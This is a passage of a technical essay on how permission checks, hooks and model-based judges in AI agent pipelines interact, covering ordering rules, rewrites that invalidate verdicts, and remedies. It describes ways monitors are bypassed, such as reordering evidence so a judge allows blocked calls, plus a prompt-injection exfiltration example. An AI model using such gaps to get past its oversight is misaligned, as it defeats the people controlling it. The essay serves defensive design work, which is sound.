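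Claude Code checks its permission rules in the order deny, ask, allow, and the first match decides. Because this order runs from most to least restrictive, the first match is also the most restrictive one. The order of ordinary rules within each list has no effect. A deny or ask rule applies to a compound shell command if it matches any part of it, and the command runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed. Sandboxed commands are an exception. By default, they run without a prompt even if an ask rule covers the whole shell tool, though a narrower ask rule, such as one for `git push`, still applies.

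Docker uses a different order for its agents: deny, then allow, then ask. If a developer allows all `git` commands but asks for confirmation on `git push`, Claude Code prompts before a push, whereas Docker's agent pushes without asking because the allow rule matches first. A team that copies its rules from Claude Code to Docker's agent can therefore lose a human approval without any error message. The order of the lines within each list doesn't matter in either product. In OpenClaw, another agent system, hooks have priorities, and a lower-priority hook can still block a call after a higher-priority hook has requested approval.

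In one documented case, Claude Code lets an approval override a denial. A mod is a plugin whose functions run inside Claude Code, and it can answer a permission check after the hooks have finished. Anthropic states that if the machine has no organisation-managed settings and the session has no Team or Enterprise login, the mod can approve a call that a hook blocked or a deny rule refused. If either is present, a call that a hook blocked stays blocked by default.

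This may be sensible for individuals, who install mods themselves and may want them to have that power, but it is risky for a team that tests under one kind of login and deploys under another. A session that runs on an API key doesn't count as a Team or Enterprise session, even if the machine has such a login stored. A hook could block a dangerous command when a developer tests it at work, but the same command could go through on a server that has the same hook and mod, an API key and no managed settings.

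### Stopping early to save time

Under deny-wins, software that runs checks one after another can stop at the first deny, because no later verdict can change the result. Programmers call this short-circuiting, and XACML's pseudocode for deny-overrides does it. The order of pure checks doesn't change the verdict, but it does change how much work is needed, because it determines which checks the software can skip.

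Evaluation should not stop at an "ask", because a later check might still deny the call. The human approver should therefore come after all the automatic checks. Otherwise, someone may spend several minutes reviewing a refund that the $100 rule would have denied immediately.

For the automatic checks, the best order follows from comparing two neighbours. Let check A cost a on average and deny a share p of calls, and let check B cost b and deny a share q. If A runs first, the software always pays for A, and it pays for B only when A doesn't deny:

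- A first: a + (1 − p)b
- B first: b + (1 − q)a

Suppose checks A and B use a and b units of resources, such as time or compute, and deny a call with probabilities p and q. Running A first uses a + b − pb on average, and running B first uses a + b − qa. Running A first therefore uses less if pb > qa, which is the same as a/p < b/q. The check that uses the fewest resources relative to its probability of denying a call should go first, and a check that never denies anything should go last.

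Suppose a pattern check takes 1 ms and denies 5% of calls, and a classifier takes 800 ms and denies 10%. Dividing time by denial rate gives 1/0.05 = 20 for the pattern check and 800/0.10 = 8,000 for the classifier, so the pattern check goes first. The average time is then 1 + 0.95 × 800 = 761 ms, compared with 800 + 0.90 × 1 = 800.9 ms in the opposite order.

Sorting checks by running time alone usually gives the same order as sorting by running time divided by denial rate. An exception is a 50 ms database lookup that denies only 0.5% of calls. Its ratio is 10,000 ms, so it belongs after the 800 ms classifier. Moving it there only reduces the average time from 846 ms to 845 ms, so a team with rough estimates of its denial rates could reasonably ignore the difference.

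With two checks, the formula works even if they deny some of the same calls. With three or more, overlap matters. If two pattern lists catch the same 5% of calls, the second denies nothing once the first has run, so it should move to the end. The order should be based on each check's denial rate among the calls that reach it, which changes with the order. Denial rates measured on ordinary traffic may also be wrong during an attack. If the checks are pure, a wrong estimate makes the pipeline slower but doesn't let any extra calls through.

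Some products give up these savings. Claude Code waits for all of its parallel hooks, so one hook's denial doesn't stop the others from running. In an example from Anthropic, one hook logs every shell command while another blocks `rm -rf`, and blocked commands are still logged. Run in parallel this way, the pattern check and the classifier would take about 800 ms on every call. Cancelling the classifier as soon as the pattern check denied a call would cut the average to about 760 ms, slightly faster than running them in sequence, but the classifier would still start on every call.

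Hooks also run before Claude Code's deny rules, so a model-based hook uses compute to judge calls that a simple text rule will refuse anyway. Developers can filter a hook so that it runs only for certain tools or commands. These filters are approximate, so Anthropic advises using permission rules rather than filtered hooks for a firm allow or deny.

Hooks that run in parallel can finish in any order, so Anthropic tells developers to write each one to act independently. A hook that only checks already does this, but if a hook changes the refund amount, another hook's verdict may be based on an amount the shop will no longer pay.

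## Hooks that rewrite the tool call

If a hook changes a tool call after a check has approved it, the approval no longer applies, because the check evaluated an earlier version of the call.

Suppose the agent requests a refund of 90 euros when one euro is worth $1.20. The shop has a rule that denies refunds over $100 but reads only the number in the amount field, and a converter that changes the amount to dollars. If the rule runs first, it compares 90 with 100 and returns "allow". The converter then changes the refund to $108, and the shop pays it. If the converter runs first, the rule reads 108 and denies the refund. Running the rule first therefore permits an unsafe refund, although the rule and the converter each do what their developers intended. A deny-wins rule doesn't help, because no check returns "deny" when the $100 rule runs first.

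A stale verdict can also block a legitimate refund. If a dollar is worth 150 yen, a refund of 9,000 yen is only $60, but if the rule runs before the converter, it treats the amount as $9,000 and denies the refund.

Not every rewrite has this effect. The order-number formatter changes a field that the $100 rule never reads, so the rule's verdict still holds. Besanson calls two controls coupled if a rewrite by one can change the other's verdict. This means that G(a) ≠ G(ρ(a)) for some action a that can occur, where ρ is the rewrite one control applies and G is the other's verdict. A developer can draw an arrow for every coupled pair to see which verdicts to recompute after each rewrite.

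Couplings are easy to miss when a check reads a value that the software calculates from other values. In Besanson's main example, a purchasing agent restocks a shop. A corrected unit cost changes how many items the agent orders, which changes the order's value and the predicted spending. A developer who looks only for checks that read the unit cost would overlook the checks on order value and predicted spending. Besanson recommends rerunning every check if the map of couplings may be incomplete.

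### What Besanson tested

Besanson ran the purchasing agent's orders through three existing control programs, which act as gates:

- The authority gate checks whether the agent may place an order of this value.
- The budget gate predicts the order's cost and carbon emissions and compares them with what remains in the budget.
- The evidence gate checks the data behind the order, for example whether a unit cost is out of date.

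The evidence gate also rewrites the tool call, replacing any unit cost that has a fixable problem with a trusted value from its own store. Besanson took the orders from a public data set of online retail sales and added artificial metadata and errors at fixed rates. The test used no language model, so any difference between two methods came from the methods themselves.

One scenario placed the authority gate's cap between the order's value at the faulty cost and its value at the corrected cost. For example, one order appeared to be worth 31.06 but was worth 40.02 after the correction, and the cap was 35.54. A method that runs all three gates once, on the original order, approves it at 31.06 and then executes it at 40.02. If the gates run again after the correction, the order exceeds the cap and goes to a human.

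Besanson repeated the comparison with 30 random seeds chosen in advance, each generating a different stream of decisions. The two methods differed on a mean of 207.5 decisions per seed, with a 95% confidence interval from 201.3 to 213.7. In the one seed that the paper breaks down in detail, the methods differed on 239 of 10,164 decisions, and each time the single check admitted an order that then broke a rule. No case went in the other direction, as the yen refund did, because the scenario's caps were placed to produce only unsafe permits. On another 200 decisions, the methods returned different labels, but the order ran under both and broke no rule.

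An audit of the orders that ran after rechecking found no violations on any seed. The audit applied the same deterministic gates to the same records as the recheck, so this result mostly confirms that the program followed its own protocol. In a separate measurement, rechecking never held an order that was clean, authorised and within budget.

In a second experiment, the budget gate also rewrote the tool call. It cut an over-budget order to the largest quantity that fit both the cost and carbon budgets, instead of refusing it. Besanson ran the cost correction and this quantity cut in both sequences. In one case, the agent wants 10 items, the faulty cost is 5 each, the correct cost is 10 each, and the cost budget is 60. If the cost is corrected first, the budget gate cuts the order to 5 items, worth 50. If the budget gate runs first, it leaves the order alone because 10 items at 5 each fit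 the budget, and the correction then raises the order's value to 100.

A little algebra shows when this happens, if we ignore carbon and rounding. Let q be the quantity, c the faulty cost, c′ the correct cost and B the budget:

- Correct first, then cut: the agent orders min(q, B/c′) items.
- Cut first, then correct: the agent orders min(q, B/c) items.

The results are the same if the two costs are equal or if q items fit the budget at both costs. If the faulty cost is too low and q items don't fit at the correct cost, cutting first leaves an order that exceeds the budget. If the faulty cost is too high, cutting first can make the order smaller than necessary, though it stays within the budget.

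Besanson tried three values for each of five inputs, a grid of 243 points, and the two orders disagreed on 86 of them (35%). They also disagreed on 150 of 200 random points between the grid values (75%). The rate depends heavily on the choice of points, so neither figure estimates how often real rewrites conflict. An earlier version of the program drew new random points after every change to the code, so a reviewer who reran it got 145 disagreements where the paper reported 140. The current version always uses the same points.

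### Rewriting first, then checking the result

Besanson's remedy separates rewriting from judging:

1. Run the evidence gate on the original action. If it replaces a value, recalculate everything that depends on that value.
2. If the budget gate can also rewrite and the corrected action exceeds the budget, cut the quantity and recalculate again.
3. Run every gate, including the evidence gate, on the resulting action.
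4. Apply the most restrictive verdict from step 3.

Only the verdicts from step 3 count. If the shop followed this protocol, a verdict reached before conversion would have no effect, whether it denied the yen refund or approved the euro refund.

The proof that the protocol works is short. The action that runs is exactly the one that every gate judged in step 3. If any gate had refused it or escalated it, the most restrictive verdict would have held it. But the proof needs seven assumptions:

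1. Each gate always gives the same answer for the same action, evidence, context and stored data.
2. Rewriting stops after a fixed number of steps. Two hooks that convert euros to dollars and back would violate this.
3. Replacing the evidence a second time changes nothing further. A hook that deducts a $10 fee on every pass would fail the equivalent test.
4. The evidence gate accepts its own replacement values. Otherwise step 3 would call for another rewrite.
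5. The software recalculates every value that depends on a rewritten one. If it keeps an old order total, the authority gate judges the wrong number.
6. Every relevant gate runs again on the final action.
7. Nothing changes the gates' stored data between the last check and execution, which is hard to guarantee when several calls run at once.

The fourth assumption only requires the gate to accept its replacement value, which can still be wrong. Besanson's evidence gate treats recently admitted values as trusted. In a simulation of daily purchasing, some of the injected errors were plausible costs that no gate could detect, so the gate stored them and later used them to "correct" other orders. This happened an average of 14.7 times per seed. Waiting for three consistent readings before trusting a value cut the average to 0.2, and using the median of three readings cut it to 1.8. Rechecking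 the replacement can't catch these errors because the gate already treats that value as trusted.

Checking once is enough if a rewrite never changes another gate's answer on any action that goes on to run. The shop could therefore skip rechecking the $100 rule after the order-number formatter has run. An earlier draft of the paper also claimed that checking once is safe only under this condition, but a reviewer found a counterexample in which a gate changes its answer only on actions that another gate blocks anyway.

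The experiments show that the fault exists and that the protocol removes it in this set-up, but not how often the fault occurs, because Besanson built the main scenario to produce it. Besanson also limits the soundness theorem to the code and the kind of rewriting tested in the paper.

### What Claude Code does with a rewritten call

A Claude Code hook rewrites a tool call by returning a field named `updatedInput`. Anthropic states that this field replaces all the arguments, so a currency-conversion hook that returns only a new amount and currency would drop the order number. Claude Code then checks the rewritten arguments against its permission rules. Converting before checking is the right order here because a deny rule applies to the call that would run.

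Claude Code runs hooks in parallel, so each one receives the arguments that the model wrote. If the shop installs its $100 limit as one hook and its converter as another, the limit hook reads 90 and doesn't block the refund, while the converter returns $108. Anthropic's hook reference doesn't describe a second round in which the other hooks read the new amount. Unless a permission rule or a person stops the refund, the shop pays $108. The shop should therefore put the conversion and the limit in the same script, which can convert the amount, compare the result with 100, and return either a denial or the rewritten call.

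If several hooks rewrite the same call, Claude Code doesn't merge their changes or guarantee which version runs. Anthropic advises against having more than one hook rewrite the same tool's input. A test may not reveal the problem, since the same version could run many times in a row.

A hook can return a verdict along with its rewrite. If it returns "ask", the user sees and approves the modified arguments that will run. If it returns "allow", the rewritten call skips the prompt, as any other call would. There is no reason for a converter to return "allow", because changing the currency doesn't check whether the refund is legitimate. Claude Code also has hooks that run when it is about to ask for permission. These can rewrite the arguments too, but by then the hooks that run before every tool call have already returned their verdicts.

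Claude Code has one explicit defence against stale verdicts. In auto mode, a classifier reviews calls in place of the user, and on some connections it reviews them on Anthropic's servers before the hooks have finished. If a hook then rewrites the call without returning a verdict, Claude Code can deny the call because the classifier reviewed different arguments. The model may request the changed call again so that the classifier can review it. If its next response repeats the changed arguments exactly, the hooks run again and can still deny the call or send it to a person. Anthropic says Claude Code discards any further rewrite, so the call runs only with the arguments the classifier reviewed.

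Discarding the second rewrite also prevents a loop. Otherwise, a hook that deducts $10 on every pass would change the call after each review, and the classifier would never check the final amount.

In terminal and VS Code sessions connected directly to Anthropic, a hook that runs a shell command can usually change the agent's own shell commands and file edits without triggering the denial. A custom refund tool isn't on the list of exempt tools, so the shop's converter could trigger it.

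### How Crush merges competing changes

Crush, a coding agent from Charm, also runs its hooks in parallel on the original arguments, but it combines their changes predictably. Each hook returns a patch containing only the fields to change. Crush waits for all the hooks to finish, then applies the patches in the order the configuration file lists the hooks. If two patches change the same field, the later one overrides the earlier. Crush's guide summarises the rule as "Last hook wins when rewriting input, but first deny wins when blocking."

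This makes the result repeatable, but it can still be wrong. If the limit hook and the converter are the only hooks, the limit hook reads 90 in either configured order and does not block the call, and Crush then changes the refund to $108. Both orders let the same unsafe refund through to the permission prompt, so a test that shuffles the configuration file would find no difference.

Merging can also create a call that no hook was designed to produce. Suppose a simple fee hook subtracts 10 from the amount, whatever the currency, and the agent again requests 90 euros. Both hooks read the original request. The fee hook changes the amount to 80, while the converter changes the amount to 108 and the currency to dollars. The table compares the final refund under different arrangements.

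| How the two hooks run | Final refund |
|---|---|
| One after the other, converter first | $98 |
| One after the other, fee first | $96 |
| Crush, converter listed first | $80 |
| Crush, fee listed first | $108 |
| Claude Code | $108 or 80 euros |

When the converter is listed first, Crush takes the currency from the converter and the amount from the fee hook, so 80 euros becomes 80 dollars. Claude Code avoids this mixture because each rewrite replaces all the arguments, but it may lose either the fee or the conversion. Running the hooks in sequence is the only way to apply both changes, though the order still determines whether the fee is $10 or 10 euros.

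Crush resolves hooks before its permission checks, and an "allow" from any hook skips the permission prompt unless another hook blocks the call. Charm's documentation includes a sample hook that removes secrets from shell commands and returns "allow" with the cleaned command. A team that copied this sample would also approve every shell command the hook processes. A hook that only rewrites should return no verdict, which leaves the prompt in place.

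Crush runs hooks only on the main agent's calls, not on those of subagents, which the main agent starts to handle parts of a task. If the shop's main agent delegated refunds to a subagent, neither the conversion nor the limit would apply. Claude Code runs the hooks from its settings files and plugins inside subagents too.

### Rewrites that never take effect

The software can also ignore a rewrite and run the original call. A user of the coding agent Cursor reported this bug on Cursor's forum in 2026, under the title *preToolUse hook updated_input silently discarded for Write tool (file creation/edit)*. The hook returned new contents for a file, but Cursor wrote the original contents to disk. Rewrites of shell commands worked in the user's tests. Someone replying on Cursor's behalf confirmed the bug.

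Claude Code has a similar documented limit. It can start shell commands through a tool called Monitor, and a hook set up only for the ordinary shell tool also runs on these commands. Anthropic notes that such a hook can deny a Monitor command but can't rewrite it.

A missing rewrite can mean a wrong amount from a converter, or a leak if the hook was supposed to remove passwords before the agent writes a file. A team that relies on a rewrite for safety should add a check that reads the version of the call that will run and denies it if the password is still there. In Claude Code, returning "deny" from the hook is safer than rewriting, because the call then can't run with either the original or the rewritten arguments.

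### Admission control in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, which runs software on groups of machines, has a well-established solution to the same problem. When someone asks it to create or change an object, such as a group of containers, the request passes through admission control before Kubernetes stores the object. Administrators can add outside services, called admission webhooks, to this process.

Kubernetes divides the process into two phases. Mutating webhooks run first, one after another, and each can change the object that the next one receives. Validating webhooks run afterwards. They can only accept or reject the object, so Kubernetes can run them in parallel, and it refuses the request if any of them rejects the object. The shop's converter would belong in the first phase and its $100 rule in the second.

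A mutating webhook can still miss changes made by a later one. If one webhook sets a download policy on every container and a later webhook adds another container, the new container has no policy. An administrator can set the first webhook's reinvocation policy to "IfNeeded", which allows Kubernetes to call it again if something has modified the object since its first call. Webhooks therefore need to tolerate a second run.

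If a repeated call to a mutating webhook modifies the object again, Kubernetes doesn't guarantee another round of calls, so the mutating phase may end with an object that one of its webhooks would still have changed. The Kubernetes project therefore tells developers to enforce firm requirements with validating webhooks, which receive the object after all the changes. This is close to Besanson's protocol, and it protects the cluster even if the mutating webhooks ran in a bad order.

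### Edit automata and composed enforcers

Fred Schneider's security automata, from 2000, model a monitor that follows a program's actions and stops the program before it breaks a policy. *Edit Automata* (2005), by Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker, extended this idea to monitors that can also suppress an action or insert a new one. By doing both, a monitor can replace an action. For example, a currency converter suppresses a refund in euros and inserts one in dollars.

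Ligatti and colleagues require that such a monitor's output always obey the policy and that the monitor preserve the meaning of any sequence that already obeyed it. A monitor that blocked every refund would satisfy only the first requirement.

A monitor that meets both requirements on its own can fail when another monitor edits its output. Suppose one monitor inserts an email to the customer before every refund, and another suppresses emails to customers who have opted out. If the opt-out monitor runs first, the other then adds an email, and a customer who opted out receives it. If the opt-out monitor runs last, it removes the email, and the refund goes out without notice. Neither order satisfies both policies. A single monitor enforcing both could suppress the refund and leave the case to a person.

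In *Compositional Runtime Enforcement* (2016), Srinivas Pinisetty and Stavros Tripakis studied this problem for monitors in series, where each edits the previous one's output, and in parallel, where each receives the original sequence and a further step merges their outputs. They showed that correct monitors don't always remain correct when combined in either way, though they do for certain classes of policy. Claude Code and Crush use a form of the parallel arrangement, and Kubernetes runs its mutating webhooks in series. Besanson describes a different kind of failure, in which one control's edit invalidates a verdict that another control has already given.

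### Choosing a remedy

The easiest remedy is to run the hooks in a fixed order. If the shop always converts the currency before it applies the limit, the euro refund never gets past the limit. The software has to follow that order, so the hooks can't run separately in parallel, and somebody has to reconsider the order whenever a team adds a hook.

Putting every rewrite in a single hook prevents hooks from overwriting each other's changes. The shop could move the conversion, the fee and the order-number format into one script, where a developer can read and test the sequence. This suits Claude Code, which gives no guarantee about competing rewrites. It is harder when different teams own the changes or when plugins include their own hooks. A check that runs alongside the single hook still receives the call as it was before the rewrite.

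Rerunning the hooks until the call stops changing lets each hook respond to the others' changes. This requires that the hooks eventually stop changing the call, and Newman's lemma gives a way to show that their order then doesn't affect the result. The software should cap the number of rounds and deny any call that is still changing after the last one. A settled call can still be forbidden. If no hook enforces the refund limit, for example, the call may settle at a refund of $108.

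Of these remedies, only checking the final call protects against an unsafe permit whatever the rewriters did. In the purchasing example, cutting the quantity before correcting the cost produced an order worth 100 against a budget of 60. A final budget check would refuse that order. The agent would lose an acceptable order of 5 items, so the sequence of rewrites would still affect how useful the agent is, but not whether it overspends.

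This protection doesn't have to double the running time. A check that doesn't rewrite anything can run once, after the last rewrite. The shop would convert the amount, deduct the fee, run the $100 rule and the fraud classifier, and then ask the human approver if necessary. No later step may change the arguments, and if the approver edits the amount, the checks have to run again.

The sensible combination for the shop is a single rewriter with a fixed internal order, followed by all the checks. Repeated passes are worth the extra complexity only if separate teams must keep their own rewriting hooks.

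A fraud classifier may also need the original call. Suppose the agent requests a refund of $5,000 and a hook lowers it to $100. The final amount is within the limit, but the original request is a strong sign that something has gone wrong. A classifier that receives only the $100 request would miss that sign. The shop can give the classifier both versions and apply its verdict to the final one, using the original as evidence.

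## Monitors that remember earlier actions or see each other's verdicts

Some rules need more information than the current call contains. Suppose the shop forbids its agent to email anyone outside the company after reading a customer's file. Reading the file and emailing a supplier are each harmless on their own, so a monitor has to remember what the agent has already done. Assume for now that calls run one at a time, so the monitor finishes recording one call before the next begins.

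If the agent reads the file and then tries to email the supplier, the monitor denies the email. If the agent sends the email first and then reads the file, the monitor allows both, because the email can't contain anything from a file the agent hadn't opened. The shop wants this difference because a monitor that ignored the order would have to either block harmless emails or let leaks through.

### Intended and accidental order-dependence

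We can write a policy with memory as a function V(h, a) that takes the history h and the proposed call a and returns a verdict. Order-dependence is intended when the policy treats two histories differently because they contain the same calls in a different order. It is accidental when the same h and a can produce different verdicts because the monitors ran in a different order.

Suppose the shop allows each customer three refunds a month. A hook adds 1 to the customer's count, and a rule denies the refund if the count is above 3. If the hook runs first, the rule reads 4 on the fourth refund and denies it. If the rule runs first, it reads 3, and the shop pays a fourth refund. The customer's history is identical in both cases, so the difference is an accident of ordering, and running the rule first produces an unsafe permit.

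Denied calls cause a similar problem. If the hook updates the count before the fraud classifier denies a refund, the failed attempt uses up one of the customer's three. If the classifier runs first and the pipeline stops at its denial, the count stays the same.

The remedy is to give every monitor the history as it stood before the call, and to update that history once, after the final verdict. The refund rule then has to deny a refund if the count is already 3. During one call, the monitors are pure checks, so a deny-wins rule gives the same verdict in any order. This remedy is not enough if calls overlap, because monitors checking two refunds can read the same count before it is updated for either one.

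### What counts as history

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a monitor called FORGE that enforces rules like the shop's email rule. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document, which contains a hidden instruction to send out internal data. The agent reads the document and then a sensitive file, then tries to email an outside address. FORGE blocks the email because the message depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data.

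FORGE records which events may have influenced which others and passes labels along those links. An event that depends on a sensitive file carries a "secret" label, and so does anything that depends on that event. If the agent summarises the file and emails the summary, the email still carries the label.

These links don't always match the order of the log. Suppose one of the shop's agents reads a customer file while a second agent, which has received nothing from the first, emails a supplier. The log has to list one event first, even though neither influenced the other. FORGE treats them as unordered, so the email gets the same verdict whichever is listed first. A monitor that looked for an earlier read in a shared log would deny the email only if the read was listed first.

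FORGE's policies are written in Datalog, a database query language in which a given set of facts always yields the same conclusions. The verdict can therefore depend on the order of the events but not on the order of the rules, unless a rule calls something unpredictable such as a model.

Policies also differ in what a later action can undo. An example policy in *Tether* (2026) forbids uploading a file that the agent copied from a sensitive one and hasn't rewritten since. The agent may upload the file if it rewrites it after copying, but not if it only did the rewriting beforehand. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes policies under which an earlier event permits an action only for a limited time.

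*Sapien* (2026) has the developer specify the allowed sequences of calls, and permits a call only if the history plus that call could begin one of them. If the shop's policy listed "look up the order, get approval, pay", it would block a payment made before the approval. With any of these languages, the developer also has to trust the program that evaluates the policy. *LEANGUARD* (2026) provides a machine-checked proof that its evaluator returns true exactly when the history satisfies the policy's formal meaning, though the proof doesn't establish that the policy itself is right.

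### Sequences in which every call is acceptable

A monitor without memory can miss a violation even if it judges every call correctly. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends five $4,800 transfers in a row to the same destination, which is suspicious even though a single transfer of that size is normal.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "compositional authorization failures" for cases in which every action passes its own check, but the run as a whole, or a pair of runs taken together, violates a wider policy. That policy covers the user's intent, the purpose of a disclosure, the origin of data, consent, and delegated authority.

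One test used a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable alone but the total could exceed what the calendar's owner had consented to. An agent running on Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. A guard that tracked cumulative disclosure reduced it to 0 of 60 and blocked none of the 120 control runs that should have gone through. A second agent, running on Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

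The comparison between the two guards is good evidence that memory made the difference, since extra caution about single actions barely helped. It is much less clear how often agents fail this way, because the task was synthetic and the two models behaved so differently.

A cumulative limit makes the order of requests matter, as it should. Suppose the owner has agreed to share up to four time slots, and a guard refuses any request that would bring the total above four. If the agent asks to share 3, then 2, then 2, the guard allows only the first request and the agent shares three slots. If the requests come as 2, 2, 3, the guard allows the first two and the agent shares four, which is still within the limit.

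Even a monitor that remembers the whole run cannot detect some violations. Suppose a scheduling assistant may reveal when someone is free but not why they are busy. It offers 10 o'clock if a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and 11 o'clock if that slot is a confidential job interview. Both times are free in both cases, so each offer is acceptable by itself, but the choice between them reveals why the person is busy.

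Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any leak of this kind. Each run is compliant on its own, so flagging it would be a false alarm. Rearranging such monitors doesn't help, because none of them would flag any of the runs.

Nine language models also saw the actions one at a time. Eight never blocked the leak in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked it in 3, compared with 1 in a harmless control. When the same models could compare both runs, eight detected the leak in all 30 trials and one in 17. Anyone worried about such leaks can compare runs offline, accept some false alarms, or generate each offer from the free/busy times alone so that the reason can't affect it.

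### When a monitor remembers something false

A monitor that learns from past calls can store bad data and use it later. Besanson's evidence gate treats the most recent cost it admitted as accurate, so in the daily purchasing workflow it used wrong but plausible costs to "correct" other orders. Quarantining a cost until three readings were consistent made this much rarer, as did using the median of three readings.

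If the gate uses the latest reading, the stored value also depends on the order in which readings arrive. Suppose three readings of a cost are $5, $5 and $9, and the $9 is an error. The gate uses $9 if the error comes last and $5 otherwise. The median is $5 in every order, though it fails if two of the three readings are wrong. The quarantine is stricter but slower, since a real price rise has to appear three times before the gate uses it.

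Besanson repeated the test on a weekly workflow with fewer substitutions. Without protection, a mean of 1.83 substitutions per seed were poisoned, meaning they used a wrong stored cost, compared with 14.7 in the daily workflow. The mean fell to 0.07 with the quarantine and 0.13 with the median. Besanson's preregistered test still failed because it required a reduction on every seed, and some seeds had no poisoned substitutions even without protection. The averages favour both protections, but the weekly workflow is weaker evidence because it had so few poisoned substitutions.

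The remedy separates using a value once from trusting it for later decisions. If the shop's fraud classifier treated every approved refund as an example of honest behaviour, one successful fraud could make the next one easier. The shop could instead add a refund to the examples only after the period for disputing the payment had passed.

### Earlier verdicts in a classifier's prompt

A pipeline can also pass one check's verdict to the next. Suppose the shop has two fraud classifiers, a lenient one that would allow a certain refund and a strict one that would deny it. If each judges the refund independently, a deny-wins rule blocks it in either order. But if the software adds the earlier verdict to the later classifier's prompt, the order can change the outcome. If the strict classifier runs first, its denial stands. If the lenient one runs first, its "allow" may lead the strict one to allow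 the refund too.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of influence on models that grade texts. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note saying that the text was a revision and giving an earlier score. The earlier score was random and always below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the note was present. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1, while Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear effect. The note also included an attempt number, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

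In a second experiment, which is closer to a permission decision, GPT-4.1 classified marketing messages as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and the researchers compared its answers with human labels. Showing the model a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy on 219 messages from 76% to 68%. Of the 167 messages it classified correctly without an earlier label, it gave 17 the wrong label it was shown.

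Telling the model to ignore the earlier judgment stopped average accuracy from falling in the message experiment, but it didn't work in a separate test on one graded text. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help in either. The safer design is to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt and combine the answers afterwards.

Neither experiment involved permission for tool calls, so the percentages may not apply to a guardrail pipeline. The models are also no longer the newest.

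### The order of the evidence

Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, tested permission decisions, though without earlier verdicts in the prompt. They gave each of 98 proposed tool calls to seven model judges, together with the policy and the conversation. The judges answered allow, ask or block. The researchers then shuffled the fields that held this evidence without changing their content.

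The most stable judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed its decision on 7% of the calls across the different orders. Qwen3.8-27B did so on 17%, K2-Horizon-375B on 26%, Gemma-3-27B on 65%, and the three least stable judges on about 90%. For the three most stable judges, every change was between allowing a call and blocking it.

A model can also answer an identical prompt differently from one run to the next, so Bounite and Iklassov repeated some prompts unchanged as a baseline. A judge that answers eleven times has more chances to give conflicting answers than one that answers twice, so the fairest comparison is between pairs of answers. For the judges other than Gemini, the two answers differed in 7–47% of pairs when the order changed and in at most 2.8% when the prompts were identical. Most of that disagreement must come from the order. For Gemini the gap is much smaller, about 3% against 1%, and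 ruling out chance would take a statistical test.

This matters for security because whoever assembles the request can choose the order. For the six judges other than Gemini, 71–86% of the calls that a judge didn't allow in the standard order got an "allow" in at least one shuffled order. The study had no correct answers to compare with, so it doesn't show how many of those calls were unsafe to allow.

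Sorting the fields into a fixed order takes this choice away from the requester, but the fixed order may be a bad one. Bounite and Iklassov also tried asking the judge three times, in three secret random orders, and accepting only a unanimous answer. Two such evaluations of the same call contradicted each other at most 2% of the time. The three answers were not unanimous on 5–65% of calls, which would then go to a person or be refused. This method is therefore practical for the shop only if its judge usually gives the same answer whatever the order.

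Studies of other tasks find similar effects. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), when judges had to pick one of two summaries, swapping the order reversed their preference in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports that seven models relied too heavily on the first of several conflicting pieces of evidence. By contrast, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that reason at length before answering were almost immune to position bias. That study used multiple-choice questions and questions about sets of documents, so a team would still have to test a reasoning model on its own tool calls.

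### Contracts between stages

A classifier is better off without earlier verdicts, but later stages often need other facts from earlier stages. Suppose a policy check approves a payment to "merchant 9", and an adapter then looks up the merchant's bank account. If the adapter is faulty or compromised, it can substitute an attacker's account. The last stage receives a payment request signed by the adapter, but the signature proves only that the adapter produced the request. The last stage can't tell whether the account belongs to the merchant that the policy check approved.

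Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, address this with a contract for each stage. The contract specifies:

- what earlier stages must already have established
- what this stage establishes if it succeeds
- which fields it must leave unchanged
- which fields it may change, and what must be true of the new value

In the payment example, the adapter may change the destination only if a trusted directory has signed a statement linking that merchant to that account. A separate verifier checks the statement, so the adapter can't approve its own change. The contracts also enforce the order of the stages. The adapter requires proof that the policy check has authorised the action, so a pipeline that ran the adapter first would fail verification. Once the whole chain passes, the verifier issues a single-use permit for that exact action, and the final stage checks again that the permit and the policy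 are still current.

Zheng and Yang tested 32 types of fault, such as a lost source label or a reused permit, in four business settings with 20 variations each. CONTINUITY prevented the harmful action in all 2,560 cases, completed all 700 legitimate tasks, and escalated all 200 ambiguous ones. The best of six incomplete designs allowed the harmful action in 65.6% of cases. That design had a policy check and a permit for the final action but didn't verify what happened between them. The full process took a median of 7 milliseconds, excluding network and model time.

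Removing only the contract checks made 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting exploitable again. Removing only the rule against widening an agent's authority made none exploitable, because other checks caught the same faults.

The zero shows only that the program enforces its own rules. Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, designed both the system and the faults, and the test used no language model. The 65.6% depends on which faults they chose to include. The contracts also preserve mistakes made by trusted sources. If the directory lists the wrong account for merchant 9, the payment passes every check and goes to that account.

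## Concurrent tool calls and the gap between check and use

Suppose the shop also caps its total daily refunds, and $100 of today's budget is left when two customers ask for $60 each. The shop can pay only one of them. Two copies of the agent handle the requests at the same time, and each refund takes two steps. The check step reads the remaining budget and allows the refund if at least $60 is left. The pay step sends the money and subtracts $60 from the budget.

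C1 and P1 are the check and payment for one customer, and C2 and P2 are the check and payment for the other. Each check comes before its own payment, so the four steps can interleave in six ways.

| Interleaving | Balances the checks read | Refunds paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
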